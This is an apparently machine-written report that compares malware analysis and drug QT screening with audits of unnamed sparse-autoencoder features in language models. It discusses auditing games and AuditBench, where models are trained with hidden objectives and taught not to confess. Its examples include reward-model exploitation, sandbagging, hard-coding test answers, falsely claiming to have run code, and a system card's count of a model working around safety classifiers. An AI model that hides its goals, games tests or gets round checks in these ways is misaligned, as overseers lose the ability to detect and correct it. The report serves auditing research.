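# Calling an unknown thing harmless: what malware analysis and drug off-target screening offer to audits of unnamed neural network features

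## Three unknowns: an unfamiliar program, a new compound and an unnamed feature

Malware analysts examine computer programs to find out whether and how they do harm. In drug development, off-target screening checks whether a compound acts on proteins other than its intended target. People in both fields regularly have to call something unfamiliar harmless, or harmless enough, knowing they have not seen everything it can do. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now face a similar task. They can split a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, called features, but a large share of these have no good description. An auditor who wants to vouch for the model has to judge those features too.

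A verdict of "harmless" is an absence-of-harm claim, a statement that a program, compound or feature does no harm, or none above a stated size under stated conditions. Most of the comparison between the three fields is original to this report. A practice from malware analysis or pharmacology that looks useful for auditing features remains an analogy until somebody has tried it on features.

The first unknown is an unfamiliar program, such as an email attachment from a stranger. The attachment is a binary, a program in machine code, and comes without the source code that a programmer could read. Its author has obfuscated the code, making it hard to follow without changing what it does, and most of the file stays encrypted until the program starts. An analyst must release the file or block it. Releasing a malicious file is the worse error, because the company may lose its network, whereas blocking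 a legitimate one delays somebody's work by an afternoon.

In drug development, the comparable decision comes before the first human trial. A compound has blocked its target enzyme in laboratory dishes and in animals, but no person has taken it. The sponsor and the regulator must decide whether a volunteer may take it, and at what dose. The body contains many thousands of other proteins, and the compound may act on one that nobody thought to test.

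Suppose an audit of a language model turns up a feature that responds strongly to a clause in a lease, a step in a bread recipe, a code comment and a line of football commentary. Nobody can see what the passages share. The auditor can pass the model with the feature unexplained, spend more time on it, or recommend that the developer suppress it, which could disrupt any useful work the feature does. The same model may contain thousands more features like it.

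### What a feature is

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers first tried to interpret single positions in these lists (single neurons), but most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they turned to directions. If we treat the list as a point in a space with one axis per number, a direction is a fixed mixture of axes. A feature is a direction that researchers treat as one unit, in the hope that it corresponds to one thing the model represents. A model may have more features than axes, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

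The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the formulation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, slightly simplified here, it replaces a vector of activations x by

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the feature directions, b is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is the strength with which feature i is active. Training minimises

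‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of λ for every active feature, so that the SAE uses few of them. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the features. The SAE produces numbered directions, and people have to find out afterwards whether they can explain what number 10,361 stands for.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is called steering, which means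 adding a feature to a running model's activations to see how the output changes. Removing a feature is called ablation. Researchers still dispute how far the features an SAE finds are the model's own units.

### How a feature gets a name

To name a feature by hand, a person reads passages that activate it and looks for what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy examples. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" concerns mathematics, and one that fires on "freind" and "recieve" concerns spelling mistakes. But an SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and studies that rely on human inspection usually cover about a hundred.

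Automated labelling uses language models to describe features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran ten million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave a second model 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and prompted it to propose a description. A scoring model then used the description, without the activations, to predict where the feature would be active. Bills and colleagues devised an older form of this scoring step in 2023 for single neurons. In their version, the scoring model estimates the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values. Paulo and colleagues preferred cheaper yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying which passages in a mixed set activate the feature.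 At their prices, descriptions for a million features would cost 200 dollars.

The description a model writes for a feature depends on which passages it sees. With only the strongest activations, it tends to write a crisp description that fails on the weaker ones, but if it sees the whole range, it may write something too broad to be useful. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study of feature extraction, passes on the advice to treat automated descriptions only as hypotheses.

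A high score means that a description predicts when a feature is active, but the description may still leave out what the feature does, which matters a good deal for an audit. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and that, when amplified, pushes the model towards the concept of war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature likely represents trade wars, bidding wars and the like. They compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 features. The descriptions matched in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%, even though both had passed their tests. Paulo and colleagues likewise found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but whose inputs have no simple description.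 A labeller that uses only inputs will tend to leave such a feature without a good name, although its effect is easy to state.

A newer method does not use dictionaries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn a whole activation vector into a paragraph of text and another to rebuild the vector from the paragraph. The paragraphs are always readable but sometimes false in their details, such as naming a particular king when the input text mentions only the dynasty. The rebuilt vectors recovered 60 to 80% of the variance, leaving the rest unexplained.

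### Why some features stay unnamed

A feature is unnamed when neither people nor automated labelling have found an adequate description of it. The number of unnamed features depends on who judges and how long they take. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each researcher assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a simple classifier extended those judgements to the rest. By this count, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained, and 43 to 46% were active on passages that shared no coherent pattern.

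The second figure is shaky. Kim and colleagues compared the hand-made labels and the classifier's labels with a reference set that one of them had drawn up with the help of a language model. The hand-made labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The researchers put 18 to 24% of the features they sorted by hand in the "no pattern" group, but that share isn't a fair estimate either, because the software had picked features for hand-sorting partly for being ambiguous. At the final stage, the researchers also spent only about a minute judging each feature from 20 passages, and they differed mainly in how strict they were about the border between "well explained" and "no pattern".

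A feature can lack a name for several reasons. The most mundane is that nobody has studied it properly. No person has examined most features in a large dictionary, and a low automated score may reflect a poor choice of passages or a labeller that considered only what activates the feature, not how it affects the output.

Some features respond to two or three unrelated subjects, each clear on its own, that no single phrase covers. Kim and colleagues concede that such features may deserve a category separate from noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. A few of these seem to take their meaning from the particular text they appear in. In one passage, a pair of opposed features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare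 from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with the pair and used a judging model to decide which of the two features each continuation resembled. The result was unclear in about 4% of cases when the judging model was given examples from the same text, and in about 71% when the examples came from other texts. If these features do take their meaning from each text, a search for one fixed label could not have succeeded.

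Finally, a feature may match no concept that people have. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call such features xeno-representations. They separate locating a feature from interpreting it, since researchers may know where it sits, when it is active and what happens when they alter it, yet be unable to say what it distinguishes. Their formal argument is that a system with N internal states allows 2ᴺ ways of dividing those states into two groups, far more than anyone could describe at a reasonable length. They acknowledge that most of these divisions play no part in the model's computation, so the argument shows that such features could exist, and experiments would have to show whether they do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls machine concepts that resist translation into human terms "alien concepts".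 It treats the claim that few or none of them are vital to a model's behaviour as a conjecture on which the whole field depends.

A concept that has no word yet may still be one that people could name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that machines have and people do not. Some evidence suggests that people can learn such concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and chose ones that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four leading grandmasters studied these concepts and then did better on positions that involved them. This is a small sample from one game with exact rules, and auditors will seldom have experts of that level available. Still, the result suggests caution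 about declaring a concept beyond human understanding. The verdict "no human concept fits" means that a search failed to find one, and its strength depends on how thorough that search was.

### What a second look has turned up

In the study by Kim and colleagues, one of the three researchers read the proposed label for feature 10361, "missing", searched the passages for it, found few matches and rejected the label. On a later pass, the same researcher noticed that the passages paraphrased the idea, with phrases such as "citation omitted", and accepted the label. The same thing happened with two other features. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the researcher worked, reading the labels before the passages, which the other two researchers had not done. There is no answer key to show whether the second verdict was right.

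The very active features that Sun and colleagues examined are a firmer case, because other researchers had suspected that they were by-products of training and had tried to eliminate them. Sun and colleagues removed the part of the activation space that these features span and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no such features appeared in it, whereas removing an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The very active features therefore reflect something in the model. Several also had identifiable functions. Some track the distance from the last sentence or paragraph break. Others, near the end of the network, raise or lower the probability of all next words that begin with a given letter. One pair was hard to interpret from the passages that activate it, and such features mostly favour rare junk tokens, but removing the pair changed how evenly the model distributes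 probability over possible next words.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the very active features, mostly in one small model, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy blends. So some features called "uninterpretable" had just not been interpreted yet, but nobody knows how many.

### How the parts correspond

| | Unfamiliar program | New compound | Unnamed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
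| Object under test | a binary, often obfuscated | a molecule with one intended target | a direction in a model's activations |
| What counts as harm | theft, damage or loss of control over data and machines | illness or injury, often through an off-target effect | a contribution to harmful output or action by the model |
| What exposure means | the machines, dates, inputs and permissions with which the program runs | dose, duration and the concentration of unbound drug in the body | how often and how strongly the feature is active on the inputs the model meets in use |
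| Who might be hiding something | the program's author | nobody in the molecule itself; possibly a sponsor with unwelcome data | by default nobody; possibly someone who tampered with the training, or the model |

The comparison is weakest in the row on harm, because a program can wreck a computer and a compound can stop a heart, but a feature acts only through the rest of the model. A feature's name also doesn't establish whether it is harmful. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and for dangerous content, and warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature with an alarming name may only recognise the subject, while an unnamed one may contribute to harmful behaviour.

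How much of each older field is relevant depends on the bottom row. Malware authors plan for the analyst, but a molecule behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Features could resemble either one. Kim and colleagues cite findings that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels for features, which would make the labelling unreliable even if the features were harmless.

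### Three strengths of claim

People use "safe" for at least three claims, which need very different evidence. The weakest is "test T found nothing". A stronger one is "any harm is below size B under conditions C". The strongest is "there is no harm under any conditions". Testing alone does not establish the strongest claim, because that claim covers inputs, doses and circumstances that no one has tried.

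A scan of the email attachment that raises no alarm normally supports the weakest claim, that this scanner found no match with the signatures it had today. Running the attachment in a behavioural sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does, adds a second claim of the same strength. The person waiting for the file tends to take these results to mean that it is clean.

Drug developers usually aim for the bounded claim. Before the first trial, they can state that animals of certain species showed no adverse effects up to a given dose, and they set the first human dose well below the human equivalent of that dose. The size of the effect and the conditions are both explicit, but applying the result to people is still an inference. In conversation, people often shorten this to "the drug is safe", which leaves out the dose, the duration and the kind of patient.

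Careful wording of this sort already exists for the behaviour of AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use "did not find any instances" of overtly malicious actions or of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. This is the weakest kind of claim, and it is worded as one. The card also reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure counts only the cases that the monitoring caught, so it is a bounded claim about the true rate only if the monitoring misses few.

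The wording is looser for single features. Templeton and colleagues called a feature "dead" if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which applied to roughly 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary and 65% in their largest. The word suggests that the feature can do nothing at all, which is a stronger claim than the definition makes. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B were inactive over ten million tokens in passages of 256 tokens. The figure was 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, and 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate dead features using prompts built from the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. They succeeded with 62% of those in the residual stream, the main channel that runs through the model's layers, and with 9.1% of those in its feed-forward layers.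 Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text. Because such input is unusual, the experiment shows that these features can fire but gives little evidence of whether they do so in use.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes a more modest report. An auditor compares a model's features with a reference collection, which may come from vetted safety models, and reports how much of the model's behaviour runs through mechanisms in the collection and how much lies outside it. The report does not classify the part outside as harmful or harmless.

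A bounded claim about the feature from the lease and the bread recipe would have to go further. An auditor might claim that, on inputs like those the model will receive in use and at activations no stronger than those inputs produce, the feature changes the rate of harmful output by less than one in a hundred thousand. To support this, the auditor would need a definition of harmful output, a sample of realistic inputs, an intervention that isolates the feature, and some knowledge of how often the test misses a feature that matters.

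## When finding nothing counts as evidence

A clean test result is worth more or less depending on how often the test misses what it looks for. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful before the test. The test has sensitivity s, the share of truly harmful items that it flags, and specificity c, the share of truly harmless items that it passes. A harmful item then passes with probability 1 − s and a harmless one with probability c, so that

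P(harmful, given that it passed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

In terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm), the same rule is

odds after the test = odds before × (1 − s)/c

Statisticians call the last factor the negative likelihood ratio, and the smaller it is, the more reassuring it is when an item passes the test. For most usable tests c is close to 1, because a test that flagged half of all harmless items would produce too many false alarms to follow up. The ratio is then roughly 1 − s. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% barely changes it, while raising sensitivity from 20% to 90% makes it eight times smaller. A test with a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 95% has a ratio of exactly 1, so passing it is no evidence that an item is harmless.

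In a hypothetical dictionary of 65,536 features, 1% (about 655) are harmful, and the test has a specificity of 95%. The table shows rounded counts for two levels of sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful features that the test flags | 590 | 131 |
| Harmful features that pass | 66 | 524 |
| Harmless features that the test flags | 3,244 | 3,244 |
| Chance that a feature which passed is harmful | 0.11% | 0.84% |

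With the weaker test, a feature that passes is almost as likely to be harmful as an untested one. One test flags 3,834 features and the other 3,375, so about 94 or 95% of the dictionary passes either way. In a real audit, the number of harmful features is unknown, so the auditor can't tell from these counts which test is better. To find out, the auditor has to run each test on items already known to be harmful, as a positive control.

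A related calculation applies when a test consists of many trials and none shows harm. If harm occurs at a true rate q, the probability of n independent trials without harm is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. To claim that a model produces harmful output less than once in 100,000 uses, an auditor needs about 300,000 trials without harm.

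The rule assumes that the trials resemble later use. A behaviour that depends on a phrase nobody typed during testing may be absent from all 300,000 trials and appear every day after release. The rule also assumes that whoever judges the outputs recognises the harmful ones. If the judge catches only one harmful output in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 15/n.

### The thorough QT study

Drug regulators have a study design that openly addresses most of these problems. After each heartbeat, the heart's main chambers must recover electrically before they can beat again. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), the QT interval runs from the start of their activation to the end of their recovery, and QTc is that interval corrected for heart rate. Some drugs delay the recovery by blocking hERG, a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells. A long delay can lead to torsades de pointes, a rare and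 sometimes fatal disturbance of heart rhythm. Vargas, Rolf and colleagues (2021), in *Time for a Fully Integrated Nonclinical–Clinical Risk Assessment*, count ten drugs that were withdrawn from the world market between 1988 and 2001 because of sudden cardiac deaths.

Terfenadine, an antihistamine, was withdrawn in the United States. According to *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment* (Pater, 2005), cardiologists had measured ECGs during its development, allegedly by eye and with callipers, and had found no effect on the QT interval. The measurement was too crude to support that negative result.

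In 2005, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, introduced the thorough QT study in guideline E14. Volunteers, usually healthy, receive the new drug, a placebo or a positive control, and the people who read the ECGs do not know which. *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), a question-and-answer document from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), gives the details.

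Investigators know before the study begins what size of effect would matter. Regulators start to worry when a drug lengthens the QTc by about 5 milliseconds (ms). The investigators compare the average QTc on the drug with the average on placebo at each time point and take the largest difference. The drug passes if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval around that difference is below 10 ms. Suppose two studies both estimate an effect of 3 ms, one with an interval from −1 to 7 and the other with an interval from −6 to 12. Neither has found a statistically significant effect, but only the first has ruled out 10 ms. An imprecise study therefore makes the drug less likely to pass, whereas the more familiar practice of declaring a drug safe when no significant difference turns up favors small, sloppy studies.

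The study also tests higher exposures than ordinary use produces. EMA defines "high clinical exposure" as the concentration that patients reach on the highest approved dose when the most unfavourable factor, such as kidney failure or a second drug, raises it. Investigators normally include a dose that takes volunteers above that level, so a negative result also applies to patients who clear the drug poorly.

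The positive control is a drug already known to lengthen QT. It must produce a significant increase in the study, with the lower end of its confidence interval above zero. Otherwise, the study has not been shown to detect any effect. The study must also be able to detect an effect as small as about 5 ms. Investigators can use a control whose effect is close to 5 ms or one whose effect is demonstrably larger. If they use a larger effect, they may have to examine the control at times when its effect is weaker, because a study that can detect 15 ms might still miss 5 ms. With either approach, the size and timing of the effect should be close to what the control normally produces. If the effect is weaker than usual, the study may also be underestimating the new drug's effect.

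Since 2015, companies have been able to replace the separate study with an analysis of how QTc changes with drug concentration, often using data from the first trials in people. They may omit the positive control in two situations. In the first, the data reach a sufficient multiple of the high clinical exposure, commonly twice. EMA does not explain why this is enough, but presumably, if the effect grows with concentration, doubling the concentration makes a dangerous drug easier to detect, which compensates for not having demonstrated the study's sensitivity. In the second, the data reach the high clinical exposure but not twice that level, for a reason the company must justify. The company can then rely on laboratory results instead, provided that the drug shows low risk in a test on hERG channels and does not lengthen QTc in animals at comparable exposures.

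If there is neither a positive control nor reassuring laboratory evidence, EMA accepts only that a drug with the same upper bound below 10 ms is unlikely to have a true average effect as large as 20 ms. An auditor of features could copy this rule and state a wider bound whenever nobody has shown that the test works.

Drug screening's use of higher doses is harder to copy in a feature audit. Steering a feature to several times its natural maximum looks equivalent, and it may expose effects that are otherwise too weak to see. But nobody has shown that a feature's effects grow steadily with its strength. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was steered this way, Claude described itself as the bridge, which was not just a stronger version of what the feature normally does. Finding no harmful effects at high strength therefore seems a poor substitute for a positive control.

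Even a well-run thorough QT study does not show that a drug won't cause fatal arrhythmias. The study measures QTc in volunteers, and EMA states that its purpose is to decide whether more data on the risk of torsades are needed, not to assess that risk in patients. Vargas and colleagues add that nobody has formally evaluated how well the study predicts torsades. But they say the whole system of laboratory and human tests has a good record, since no newly approved drug had left the market because of unexpected QT prolongation by the time they wrote.

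### Whether laboratory tests could replace the study

Thorough QT studies usually find nothing. Vargas and colleagues, 35 scientists from drug companies, cite one review in which 123 of 154 drugs were negative and another in which 107 of 150 were. They put the cost of more than 450 such studies at over a billion dollars, and argue that a drug should not need one if it has already tested negative in two laboratory tests, one of how strongly it blocks hERG channels in a dish and one of its effect on QTc in animals. They count a result as negative if it leaves a large enough safety margin, provisionally 30-fold for hERG and 10-fold for the animals. They calculate that a drug with two negatives has a 3.8% chance of lengthening QTc in people and about a 0.1% chance of being able to cause torsades.

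The five US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) members of the ICH working group replied in the same journal. In *Translational Models and Tools to Reduce Clinical Trials* (Strauss, Wu and colleagues, 2021), they agree that two negative results make harm unlikely but do not accept that anyone can state the probability so exactly.

The first figure is easy to reconstruct. The industry authors start from a 20% chance that a new drug lengthens QTc, close to the 19% of reports received by the FDA between 2016 and 2020 that were positive. In their pooled data, each laboratory test has a sensitivity of only 65 to 67% and a specificity of 85 to 86%. Each negative result therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.4, and two of them bring 20% down to 3.8%. Multiplying this way assumes that the two tests miss different drugs. If both missed exactly the same drugs, the second negative would add nothing,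 and the probability would stay at about 9%. Some overlap is plausible. Vargas and colleagues note that a drug with two negatives may still lengthen QTc through a breakdown product that only the human body makes. Neither test would catch this unless somebody had identified the product and tested it as well.

The figure for torsades is less reliable. Strauss and colleagues point out that the industry authors averaged published studies of between 12 and 367 drugs without giving the larger ones more weight. The animal test had only three studies, and the smallest, with 12 drugs, reported perfect sensitivity and specificity. The laboratories had used different protocols and different definitions of harm, and good results may have been more likely to be published. When Strauss and colleagues used the lowest sensitivity and specificity from any of the studies, the probability of torsades after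 two negatives rose eightfold, from 0.15% to a still low 1.2%.

How far a single negative result lowers the probability of harm depends on the test. If a drug starts with a 10% chance of causing torsades, a negative result lowers that to 3.2% with a moderately good test (77% sensitivity and 77% specificity) and to 1.1% with a strong one (91% and 88%). A stricter threshold does not always lower it further. In one set of 28 drugs, raising the required hERG margin from 50-fold to 100-fold increased sensitivity from 83% to 90% but cut specificity from 61% to 37%, and the probability of torsades after a negative result stayed at 3.0%.

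The FDA authors have the stronger argument on the numbers, because the industry's estimate depends on sensitivities that nobody had measured well. The final 2022 text reflects this: two negative laboratory results can stand in for a positive control or support a finding of low risk, but most small-molecule drugs still require ECGs recorded in people. Clario's *ecg evaluation in early clinical trials*, an abstract on the website of a company that sells trial services, mentions a drug that lengthened QTc in people despite negative laboratory tests. One case can't show how often this happens, but it confirms that two negatives can be wrong. According to *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans*, current methods will probably change little until researchers have filled the gaps in what they know about the laboratory models.

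### The auditing game of 2025

For neural networks, the nearest thing to a control drug is a planted-behaviour model. Researchers train a model to have a known hidden behaviour, then see whether auditors can find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early example.

Researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these flaws were real. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The researchers then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also began to exploit flaws left out of this training, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general aim of earning high scores from reward models. They then trained it never to admit to this aim.

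Four teams of auditors then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. After a period of open investigation, they received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours it produced. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and all three found the small part of it that described the flaws. The fourth team had no access and failed.

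One researcher on the best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder to find these documents within 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked equally well. The features were more useful in a second experiment, where searching the training data for the model's chocolate omelette recipe would have turned up only more recipes. While the model was writing the recipe, features about reward-model flaws were active among those about cooking, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

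The game is a very weak measurement of sensitivity. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%, and the four teams did not have the same access. The game also included no clean model, so it couldn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective that wasn't there. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and doubts that real training data will usually contain a small part that explains everything.

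Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, which are language models with tools for chatting with the target and searching its data and features. A single run solved the same game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%, partly because single runs tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Sensitivity therefore depends on both effort and method, and a statement that an audit found nothing should include how long the audit lasted. Both rates may overstate the agents' ability, because their developers had refined them on this game.

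### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that uses 56 models instead of one. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 14 behaviours planted across them. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, another quietly favours Russian interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

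The researchers planted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that only showed examples of evasive answers or a harsher one that also penalised confessions. Each combination of behaviour, planting method and suppression method produced one model, for a total of 56.

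The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings of texts, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that inspect or alter activations did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and steering the target towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, because the steered model often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

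The target model's training affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and given the harsher training. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and asked a model to guess the behaviour from the output alone, or told it the behaviour and asked whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that scored well this way did little for the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. When it could ask the target to continue raw text, it never did so in two thirds of the runs. In other runs a tool distracted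 it. Agents that read summaries of earlier test conversations asked the target about a third as many questions as agents without them.

The agent could also have relevant evidence and still not guess correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. On a model hostile to AI regulation, however, features about AI governance and regulation raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

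The sensitivity used in Bayes' rule should therefore be that of the whole audit, including whoever interprets the output. A tool's score in isolation will often be too high. Terfenadine's effect was presumably there in the ECG traces too. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of hiding a behaviour like those in AuditBench, and generously assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the agent with chat alone finds nothing, the chance falls to 6.7%. With the best tool it falls to 4.5%, and at the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, only to 8.0%. Stronger agents than Claude Haiku 4.5 exist and would probably do better, but their success rates would need to be measured in the same way.

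This calculation goes beyond what AuditBench measures, which is how often an auditor can name a behaviour that is certainly there. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent must make ten guesses every time, so it can never report that it found nothing. To support a claim that harm is absent, the benchmark would need to include models without a planted behaviour and let the auditor report that they are clean.

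### How closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The control in a QT study can belong to a different class of drugs from the one under test, because the study measures a single quantity and a delay of 5 ms looks much the same on an ECG whatever caused it. An audit for hidden behaviour has no such common scale. Whether the auditor succeeds depends on what the behaviour is, what triggers it and how it got into the model, so finding one behaviour is weak evidence that the auditor would find another. The resemblance between control and target therefore matters far more in a network audit than in a QT study.

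Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But planted behaviours may also be too hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, and their scores for general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. A measure of how natural their written reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%.

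Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler training method, which repaired much of the damage. They then applied the logit lens, a technique that translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they make more likely. The lens tended to recover the hidden rule better in the models whose general abilities had improved most. In a second collection, of 19 models, the correlation between its success and general knowledge was 0.76. A tool may therefore look worse on a damaged control than it would on a healthy model, although the models in both collections have only one or two billion parameters and a correlation does not establish the cause. Still, one bias makes planted behaviours easier to find and another makes them harder, so no simple correction turns a benchmark score into a sensitivity for natural behaviours.

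Controls can also be faulty. After the first AuditBench experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some of their models kept writing past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. They traced this to an error in the data for the harsher training against confession, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used only seven of the AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, selected because they showed the planted behaviour clearly. In a QT study, a negative result is invalid if the control drug fails to show its usual effect. An audit benchmark needs the same check, or auditors will be blamed for missing a behaviour that was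 barely present.

One remedy is to use natural behaviours already found by other means as controls. Kane and colleagues tested a new method this way. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let the training change only a small share of the adjustable parameters, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will need less change to display it openly. Other researchers had discovered, through a very large search for prompts, that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When training could change only 5% of these parameters, the model reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced for this behaviour. It reached 0% for two behaviours that the search had not found, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. The method also separated Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations, from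 two models that do not.

This is better evidence than another model with planted behaviours would give, because nobody put these behaviours there deliberately. But it covers only two behaviours, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour before writing the examples. And the two behaviours that serve as negatives count as absent only because an earlier search failed to find them, so the new method's measured specificity depends on how sensitive that search was.

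Researchers are therefore cautious about generalising from planted behaviours to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses auditing games to motivate its method, but says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. Anthropic likewise warns that the behaviours in its test models may be unrepresentative. The defensible use of models with planted behaviours is to expose weak audits. An auditor who misses most of the behaviours in AuditBench has little basis for vouching for an ordinary model. Finding them all is a necessary test, but how that result relates to finding natural behaviours is still unknown.

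Unnamed features are a further gap in this evidence. The sparse-autoencoder tool in AuditBench shows the agent features with their written descriptions, but a filter first removes places in the text where the active features do not form a coherent theme, on the assumption that they are noise. This probably removes features without a good description, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about behaviours that depend on them. The reward-model features in the auditing game had a recognisable subject, and the planted objectives used to test reference feature atlases are known at the level of the whole model.

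A suitable control for the dictionary of 65,536 features would have to work at the level of single features. Researchers could plant a harmful behaviour, use ablation to find the features that carry it, and keep those that neither people nor automated labelling can describe. They could then mix these with unnamed features that have no measurable effect on the behaviour and count how many of each kind the auditor's test flags. None of the experiments above did this, so the sensitivity of any test for harmful unnamed features is still unmeasured.

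## Running the unknown thing under observation

The most direct way to find out what an email attachment does is to open it on a disposable machine. A behavioural sandbox automates this. Analysts depend on sandboxes because packing keeps much of a program's code unreadable until the program runs.

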